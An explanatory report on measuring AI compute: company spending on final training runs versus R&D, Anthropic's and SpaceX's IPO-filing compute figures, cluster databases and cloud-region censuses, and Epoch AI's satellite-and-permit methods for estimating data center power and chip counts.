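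At 25% utilization and $2.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.5 million. The same run costs $5.6 million at 15% utilization and $3.00 per chip-hour, and $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50. So the cost is uncertain by a factor of almost five even when the FLOP count is known exactly. Denain and Wu use 50,000 random combinations of the inputs to get a range for each company.

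Companies pay for a model's computing before they release it, so the researchers match each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. They then add Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion (estimated) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% |
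| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% |

On these figures, about 77% to 90% of what the developers spent on R&D compute went to experiments, generating training data, models they never released and other research. A regulator who knew the exact cost of every released model would still be missing that spending.

The general pattern looks solid, since final runs' shares of spending would have to be wrong by a factor of two or more for those runs to become the majority. The individual percentages are much less certain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because total spending still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from other companies. It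 also has some equipment of its own, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

The article is also inconsistent about utilization for reinforcement learning, giving 5% to 20% in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The lower range would make the same amount of reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

Final training runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips used for experiments spend more time idle, between runs or after a failed job. If final runs took 10% of the money and ran at 30% utilization, while everything else ran at 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

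Denain and Wu also considered whether companies that trail the leaders can skip much of the experimentation by reading published research or training on a stronger model's outputs. If so, a larger share of their spending should go to final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits this pattern and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. If followers can skip most of the experimentation, limiting their computing capacity will hold them back less than you would expect from the leaders' budgets.

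### Anthropic's compute expense

Denain and Wu hoped that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data when they went public. Anthropic later filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the US version of a prospectus, on October 26. According to its cover, the information "is not complete and may be changed", and Anthropic changed it in amendments on November 2 and November 10.

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as a separate expense. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $9.86 billion for the third quarter alone, based on the first amendment to the IPO filing.

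That was 77% more than in the second quarter, but Anthropic's computing capacity probably grew by less. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of its compute came from short-term deals, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Converting the quarter's spending into chips at the long-term price would therefore overestimate the number of chips.

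The filing partly separates R&D spending from the cost of serving customers. Sebastian Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D. These can't both be compute costs, because they total $12.1 billion and the whole compute line is $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the entire R&D budget, including salaries. The $2.4 billion seems more reliable, because it implies a margin of about 85% on $16.3 billion of revenue, matching the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

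If all of the $2.4 billion was for computing, serving customers took about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Herrera and Kahn report that this cost grew 135%, which implies it was about $1 billion, or 44% of compute spending, a year earlier. So R&D's share seems to have grown, even while revenue rose about fourteenfold.

But this split separates the cost of serving customers from R&D, which doesn't match the division between inference and training. R&D includes a great deal of inference, such as the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning and the text it generates as training data. The cost of serving customers may also include things other than computing, and a company may record the cost of its free users elsewhere.

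### What the commitment totals count

Anthropic has also promised to buy or lease future capacity. Press reports of the total range from $542 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because the October filing left it blank and journalists had to add up the parts.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts $417 billion of deals with various providers, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. The added capacity is for Google TPUs, according to Sean. It is less clear which suppliers the $417 billion covers. Forlini says Anthropic signed for it on December 31, 2025, but the company signed its large Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. The December date may be an accounting cutoff.

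Herrera and Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, of which $389.9 billion was from four suppliers. The $389.9 billion is the sum of $114.5 billion from Google, $110.0 billion from Amazon, $44.9 billion from Microsoft and $120.5 billion from SpaceX. The first three are minimums, but Forlini describes the SpaceX figure as a maximum, so "at least" is too strong for the total. Two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, account for most or all of the other $85 billion.

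Chip leases raise Herrera and Kahn's total by up to $275 billion, to as much as $750 billion. That increase matches the sum of the $125.2 billion in lease payments for data center capacity dedicated to Anthropic and the upper estimate for the extra TPUs, both from Forlini's article. The match could be a coincidence, because reports on an earlier draft of the prospectus also gave a total of $750 billion, but with a different breakdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, lists over $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom and up to $150 billion that was still under negotiation.

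Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at "roughly $800b" in a list of takeaways that doesn't itemize them. Anthropic later gave its own total in the November amendments to the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers the latest version.

| Total | Filing version | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
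| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of deals, plus the extra TPUs | Forlini |
| $475 billion | October 26 | Cloud purchases only, with SpaceX at its maximum | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | October 26 | Not itemized | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute | Rijo |
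| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The company's own total is the best one to use, though a broader one is possible. Sean notes that Anthropic left the extra TPUs out of its table of obligations. If the $895.4 billion comes from that table, adding the TPUs would bring the total above $1 trillion.

Some of the increase was real, as the Google minimum rose from about $111 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion a week later. The rest of the gap between the early press totals and the company's own is harder to trace, but Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) reported that much of the $895.4 billion relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for dedicated data centers that its partners build and manage.

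None of these totals measures capacity that exists today. Only $70.7 billion of the latest total is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half is due after 2030. Some of the capacity may never arrive, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver.

### The same contract from SpaceX's side

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and filed its own prospectus in May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that SpaceX had agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Anthropic's figure of up to $120.5 billion is much higher because it covers a series of deals running into October.

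SpaceX also disclosed that either side could end the May agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, three months' rent is $3.75 billion, less than a tenth of the headline value. A researcher who treats the whole agreement as guaranteed capacity through 2029 is therefore assuming that neither company will end it early. The later deals may have stricter terms.

The prospectus is also evidence of what SpaceX spends as an owner. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* reports $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI data centers and chips in 2025, and $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These totals don't separate chips from buildings and power equipment. FundaAI, an investment newsletter, cautions that the 2025 accounts combine SpaceX and xAI as though they had already been one company.

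xAI had been the only major independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, so its chip count was a fair guide to its computing capacity. The rental deal also makes that count less reliable, because xAI's parent now rents part of the capacity to a competitor.

### What the filings leave out

Anthropic's filing lists its suppliers and the types of chip (Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD), but gives amounts in dollars rather than numbers of chips. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Its minimum commitments don't show this, because they cover future years and Anthropic may buy more. Anthropic also hadn't filed the compute contracts by early November, although Strauss and O'Reilly argue that SEC rules require it to.

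Suppliers' filings add a little information. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering compute. This suggests that deliveries are under way but doesn't show how large they are.

Site-by-site figures are missing too. A passage from SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, describes Anthropic's capacity as "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", SpaceX's two large data center sites, without dividing it between them. Even someone who knew the exact size of both sites couldn't work out how much of either one Anthropic uses.

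SpaceX does give a chip count for another contract, under which Google will pay $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 150,000 GPUs at that price, or about 570,000 at $3.00, the top of Denain and Wu's range. The $3.00 price is for an older and slower chip, so the two estimates would differ less in computing capacity than in chip count, but we can't tell from the monthly payment alone which count is closer to the actual number.

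Converting dollars to FLOP is harder still. It requires the price and speed of each type of chip, and Anthropic moves work among four chip families. It also requires utilization, which none of these companies reports in its accounts. The comparison that Denain and Wu made for MiniMax and Z.ai also needs an estimate of the FLOP in each final training run. Both Chinese companies publish enough about most of their models to estimate this, but Anthropic doesn't. Even a complete account of its R&D spending therefore wouldn't show how much of it went into Claude's final training runs.

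## Lists of clusters compiled from public announcements

Company filings contain little about individual sites, so some researchers have compiled lists of clusters from what owners announce in press releases, news reports and papers about their models. These lists can give a cluster's size, owner and location, but they leave out clusters that nobody has publicized, which probably hold most of the world's AI computing capacity.

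### The Top500

The best-known list of powerful computers is the Top500, published twice a year since 1993. Owners who want to be listed run the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark and submit the result. HPL measures how fast a machine solves equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity. IT-Online reported that the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL using only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers.

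Submission to the Top500 list is voluntary, and companies leave out most of their large AI clusters. In early 2025 the top system was El Capitan, a US government machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, put its speed for AI work at 22% of that of xAI's Colossus, which wasn't on the list. The problem may be getting worse. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reported that the November 2026 edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centers absorb new hardware.

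The Chinese entries are especially misleading. According to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*, their number fell from 63 to 46 in the June 2025 edition, and none of the 46 was new. But insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China had several systems in El Capitan's class that it hadn't submitted. In June 2026, LineShine entered the list in first place, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as "previously unlisted". The earlier decline evidently reflected what China chose to submit.

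People still use the list to compare countries. The World Bank used it to estimate that high-income countries had 97% of top-500 computing capacity in June 2025. China isn't a high-income country, so including its unsubmitted machines would have lowered that figure.

### Searching for clusters one by one

Pilz and colleagues tried to build a list without relying on submissions from owners. They defined an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such system at the time. By March 2025, this cutoff had reached about 2,000 H100e.

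"Trends in AI Supercomputers" draws on Google searches for nine terms, such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", repeated for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted about 2,500 possible clusters from the more than 20,000 resulting pages. The researchers then looked up each candidate's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. They also took entries from the Top500 list and Epoch AI's database of notable models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

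This produced about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, plus some older ones. For the main analysis, the researchers removed planned systems, likely duplicates, doubtful cases and systems that might be spread over several campuses, which left 389 from 2019 onward. They calculated the growth rates from only 57 of these, the ones that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

The results describe clusters as of early 2025. The speed of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from faster chips. Their power needs and hardware costs had doubled about every year. Colossus, the fastest, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed around 300 megawatts of power. The United States hosted about 75% of the recorded capacity and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from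 less than 40% in 2019.

China's share is 15% when measured by 16-bit speed but at most 11% in H100 equivalents (H100e), where the paper gives 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. A system with only a 16-bit figure counts for half as much in H100e, and China's total is close to what it would be if nearly all of its records had only that figure.

Epoch AI, which hosts the data under the name GPU Clusters, has since discontinued the dataset in favor of one that tracks individual data center sites. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a list that is still active, counts Nvidia GPUs by owner up to July 2026 and separates running chips from those that companies are still installing or have only announced.

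### How much the dataset covers

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They got this figure by comparing their records with outside estimates of how many chips of each type existed and how many each company had.

| Chips | Outside estimate, to the end of 2024 | In the dataset | Published coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
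| A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| H800 and A800 (made for China) | Over 200,000 | 2,000 | Under 1.5% |
| H20 (made for China) | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s (2024 only) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
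| Apple's H100s | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The outside estimates are rough, and some contradict each other. The H100 row also has an arithmetic problem, since 830,000 out of 2.5 to 4.5 million is 18% to 33%. The upper estimate of 4.5 million is probably too high, since Nvidia counted only 4 million Hoppers sold outside China as of October 2025, so the true coverage of H100s is unlikely to be at the bottom of the range.

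Epoch AI's later sales data support the overall figure better. They imply that the world had about 6.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. The dataset's totals for the United States, China and the European Union add up to about a million, or 15% of that.

Some chips are missing because the researchers counted only clusters located in one place. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 but didn't make clear whether each was on one campus, so the researchers left them out, and Amazon's coverage was zero. They also excluded 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owned, which might have been in several places.

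A more relevant test for a regulator interested in the largest models is whether the dataset includes the clusters that trained them. Pilz and colleagues found a plausible match for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, but official confirmation for only a third. None of the three Claude models among the 25 had a match.

### Testing the recorded shares

Despite the low coverage, the authors believe that the overall distribution "remains broadly representative". They are more confident about countries and sectors than about companies, and they were wise not to compare companies. The dataset contains almost 19 times as many H100s for Meta as for Google, whereas the outside estimates put Meta's total at about twice what Google bought in 2024 alone. It also omits nearly all of Google's TPUs.

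The main support for the country shares is a comparison with IDC's estimate of total Chinese capacity, which suggests that the dataset covered between 10% and 20% of it each year from 2020 to 2024. The authors think US coverage is similar. But that range leaves room for a large error in the shares. If the dataset covered 20% of US capacity, 10% of China's and 15% of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 25% and the US share 63%. If it instead covered 10% of US capacity and 20% of China's, China's share would be about 8% and the US share 84%.

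The United States is well ahead either way, but this dataset can't show whether China has a tenth or a quarter of the world's capacity. Other evidence points toward the lower end. IDC's figure for China at the end of 2024 is about 11% of the world total implied by the sales data. China's share in Epoch AI's ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips, is about half that.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. China's recorded capacity grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's estimate grew only 1.7-fold, so better coverage accounted for about half of the apparent growth factor. The compilers are unsure whether China's rise to about 40% of recorded capacity in early 2022 was real. One large cluster can also noticeably change countries' shares. Colossus had slightly more 16-bit capacity than all recorded Chinese systems combined, and without it China's share would have been about 19%.

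The sector figures have a more predictable bias, because governments publicize their systems much more than companies do. Suppose the dataset covered half of government capacity but only 12% of company capacity throughout the period. Leaving aside jointly owned systems, companies would have owned about 96% of capacity in 2025, but they would already have owned about 74% in 2019. In this example, the data understate companies' share in both years but overstate the shift toward companies, whereas Pilz and colleagues suggest that their data may understate the shift. The dataset supports the conclusion that companies dominated by 2025, but it can't establish that they owned a minority of capacity in 2019.

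The nine-month doubling time is less exposed to these problems because it depends on the largest clusters, which owners have the most reason to announce. The estimate would still be wrong if companies such as Google had hidden clusters large enough to change the top ten, and had hidden more of them in some years than in others.

### Why owners keep quiet

A company that announces a huge cluster may impress investors, but it also shows competitors how much capacity it has. Announcing a smaller cluster brings little publicity, so companies may report only their largest. Disclosure also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia and AMD want to advertise their customers' projects because this helps them sell chips. Google had no such reason to publicize TPUs while it used them only in its own data centers.

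For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, about where cloud companies keep their GPUs. None was willing or able to give a number or point to a public source for one. Companies that announce a cluster are often vague about its size. Amazon described one type of cluster as having "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr offered "thousands" of AMD chips, so Pilz and colleagues had to guess the sizes.

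Fear of US sanctions gives Chinese owners another reason for silence. In 2019 and 2021, after announcements of new Chinese supercomputers, the United States restricted exports to the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers. Pilz and colleagues think this is probably why China began to release less information. The export controls on AI chips introduced in October 2022 gave owners more to hide, especially if they were using smuggled chips. However, secrecy doesn't seem to have reduced the dataset's coverage of China. The number of Chinese systems added each year fell in 2021 and 2022 but had risen again by 2024.

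### The anonymized Chinese records

Epoch AI hides the names of the Chinese clusters in its public dataset, removes the links to sources and rounds the figures to one significant digit. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding these clusters. They feared that publicity would destroy the sources, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had gone blank or started serving malware. In its documentation, Epoch AI mentions reports that China had become less open in response to coverage by American think tanks. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request.

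The precaution seems reasonable, but it makes the data much less useful to everyone else. A public figure of 10,000 chips could mean anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000, though rounding errors partly cancel out in a national total. The missing names and links are a bigger problem because, without them, outsiders can't check a record against its source, notice that two records describe the same cluster, or look for the site in satellite images. They also can't tell whether coverage of China improved in 2024 because owners disclosed more or because the analysts searched better.

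The public data may also hide which chips the Chinese clusters use. Of the 482 public records, 466 give a country, but only 284 name an owner, 283 give a chip type and 286 have a source link. The last three counts are so close that most of the gaps are probably in the same records, the anonymized Chinese ones. If so, a researcher studying export controls can't use the public version to separate Chinese clusters built with Nvidia chips from those built with Huawei's.

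### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues used information that cloud companies must show their customers instead of relying on announcements. A customer who rents computing capacity chooses a cloud region, which is a group of connected data centers in one area, and can see which chips are available there. In October 2023, the researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and recorded whether each region offered any of Nvidia's H100, A100, V100, H800 or A800 chips.

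They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful of them. Eight of those were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The researchers sorted the countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" is the 17 countries with A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training.
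- The "Compute South" is the 13 countries with nothing better than the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for inference.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else.

The purpose was to find out which governments could regulate AI through data centers on their territory. A Compute North country could require checks before a developer trains a model there, while a Compute South country would have more influence over which models companies run locally.

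Lehdonvirta, Hawkins and Wu repeated the exercise in 2025 with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27. US companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. A European government may therefore have jurisdiction over a building whose operator is under US jurisdiction.

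The two rounds are hard to compare. China's count fell from 27 regions to 22, and Argentina, Chile and Peru each went from one to none. Providers may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

The OECD adopted the approach in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, following a working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues. *The geography of AI compute*, also from the OECD, notes that the approach is cheap, transparent and reliable, and that nine providers account for over 70% of global spending on public cloud services. The OECD now collects the data automatically through the providers' programming interfaces, covers more types of chip, including TPUs and Trainiums, and divides regions into smaller "availability zones". The data do not yet include Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave.

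None of these versions measures how many chips a region has. A region with a few hundred A100s counts the same as one with 50,000. In the 2023 census, China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, although every estimate of capacity puts the United States far ahead. The OECD classifies each zone by its best chip, so a zone with a single A100 offering is in the same top tier as a zone full of Nvidia's much newer B300s. Region counts also miss most growth in capacity. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that six major providers increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, a year in which the world's AI computing capacity tripled.

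The census also omits private clusters, government machines and most neoclouds. Finland falls into the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* maps the regions of 18 neoclouds.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and weights each by its investment value, as a stand-in for computing capacity. By that measure, US companies operate 48% of the total. Weighting by investment approximates capacity better than counting projects equally, but the share of investment that goes to chips varies by project.

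## Satellite images and building permits: finding and sizing data centers

Data centers that companies don't announce still appear in satellite images, and local authorities often have records of them. Epoch AI uses both sources for its AI Data Centers dataset, which was originally called Frontier Data Centers and replaced an earlier dataset, GPU Clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the first version, which covered 13 large sites in the United States. The dataset has since grown to 99 sites in several countries. Epoch AI puts their combined IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, at 15.7 gigawatts (GW).

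Overhead images don't show the chips inside a data center. The researchers instead count cooling equipment, estimate IT power from it, and then estimate the number of chips from the power. Each step adds an assumption, so the power estimates are more reliable than the chip counts.

### Finding a site

Most searches start with a tip, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as sources. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park.

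From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment, which usually stands around the building or on its roof and looks like rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators, which are mostly diesel and stand in rows beside the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray slab covered with electrical equipment, but in China it is often inside a building.

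The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's dataset, treats such features as guidelines because designs vary between companies and countries. The author also warns that it may not be feasible to find data centers from images without already knowing roughly where they are.

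### Dating construction

Large sites open one building at a time over months or years, so a single completion date doesn't describe their growth. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and show when land clearing begins and when roofs go on, but each pixel covers about ten meters, which is far too coarse for counting cooling fans. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and each image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

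The date a building starts operating is harder to establish because the last stage of work happens indoors. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* examines a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, and estimates that Building 1 became fully operational around September 26, 2025. An image from that day showed finished equipment and neatly parked cars at Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Four days later, the site's developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live.

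Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete in satellite images by March 24, 2026, but there were fewer cars outside. On April 22, Oracle said that 200 megawatts (MW) was operating at the site, which is about what two buildings use. Epoch AI therefore gave late May as the opening date for Buildings 3 and 4. An estimate based on the images alone could have been two months early.

The researchers had fewer company statements for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates several buildings there partly by colored smears over the cooling fans. These appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and a spinning fan moves in between. The smears, like water vapor above a cooling tower, suggest that the cooling is on, but a half-empty building could produce both signs too.

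Satellite images are also useful for checking company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists study compares images of a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its developer, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule was certainly too optimistic. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April its date for the initial phase was December 2026.

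### What permits add

Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak demand, in which case adding up the capacities gives an estimate of the site's total power. But some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

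Gas turbines need an air permit too. The applications can contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, so they are among the best sources on a site's future, but plans change. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Microsoft prepared the ground for one layout, but by May 2026 it had regraded part of the site for a new nine-building design.

A permit also shows only what a company may install. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12.

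### From cooling fans to electrical power

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about power. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a data center can't run more equipment than it can cool. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

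IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's maximum total power to its IT power. The researchers assume 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless they have better evidence. They estimate a cooling unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, which show how capacity varies with the unit's floor space and the number and diameter of its fans.

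One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

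144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures for cooling capacity differ by less than 1%, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only 79 MW of IT power for each building. If the overhead were no more than 1.2, the same towers would imply at least 175 MW. The site's summary doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, or the researchers may have had better evidence about the electrical supply. The permit therefore confirms that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity, but not that the IT power estimate is right.

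### From power to chips

If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they can calculate its power from that, and they trust the result more than an estimate from cooling. Usually they don't know, and have to work in the other direction:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory, networking and ordinary processors. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, based on an Nvidia system.

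Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and nobody outside knows whose chips it holds. If they are Google's TPUv7s, which draw about 960 watts each on Epoch AI's figures, the calculation is:

100,000,000 watts ÷ (960 watts × 1.74) ≈ 60,000 chips

If they are Nvidia B300s, each chip uses about 2,200 watts of IT power, including overheads, so the site has only about 45,000. Both power figures are worked backward from sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the dataset. The two guesses are closer in computing capacity, at about 140,000 H100e for the TPUs and 114,000 for the B300s, because a B300 is slightly faster than a TPU.

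A wrong guess about the chip generation matters much more. At Omaha, the dataset lists about 40,000 H100e for Building 1 and a projected 401,000 for Building 5, which is expected in 2028 and has the same 79 MW. The difference is already large at completed sites. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* lists 101,000 H100e at 237 MW, while Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* lists 198,000 H100e at only 141 MW, because the researchers think Lincoln has newer TPUs.

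The researchers guess the chip type from their estimates of which chips each company owns, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. At Huawei's Wuhu site, a revised guess about the chip mix cut the estimated capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026, while the power estimate fell by only 1%.

### How accurate the estimates are

A cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large when it identified the equipment type correctly. Where it could check the model's predictions against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggests that 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. Epoch AI adjusted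 the model after comparing it with the reference data, so the model may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar designs.

For Abilene, the researchers had six sources on total power, including company reports and their own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. The current record lists 103 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026, Oracle announced that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. This is good evidence for the figure, but because Crusoe had already reported the same number, it is weaker evidence of how well the cooling model would do at a site with no company disclosures.

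The worst published error was for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The researchers applied their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was clearly too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The current record puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original estimate. Its listed evidence includes company disclosures and regulatory filings, but not the cooling model.

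The Fairwater mistake was easy to notice because the resulting estimate was absurd. If the wrong cooling type had led to an estimate of 700 MW, the researchers might have accepted it. The risk of accepting a wrong estimate is greatest at sites with no permit or company figure to compare against, where an independent estimate would also be most useful.

Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 provide another test. It expected Fairwater's first phase to open in March 2026, and Microsoft announced the opening on April 16. It expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total power in July, but its current timeline puts that around November 1. It expected Meta's Prometheus to reach 1 GW in May, but the site now has 676 MW of IT power, which would be less than 1 GW in total even with an overhead of 40%. It forecast 1.4 million H100e for SpaceX's Colossus 2 during 2026, close to the current estimate of 1.475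 million. But that estimate comes from the same researchers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than Microsoft's opening date.

### Heat and exhaust

Ordinary photographs show construction progress better than they show whether a finished building is in use. Thermal cameras could help, since a working data center gives off heat. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends them for future research and points to HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that can take thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels.

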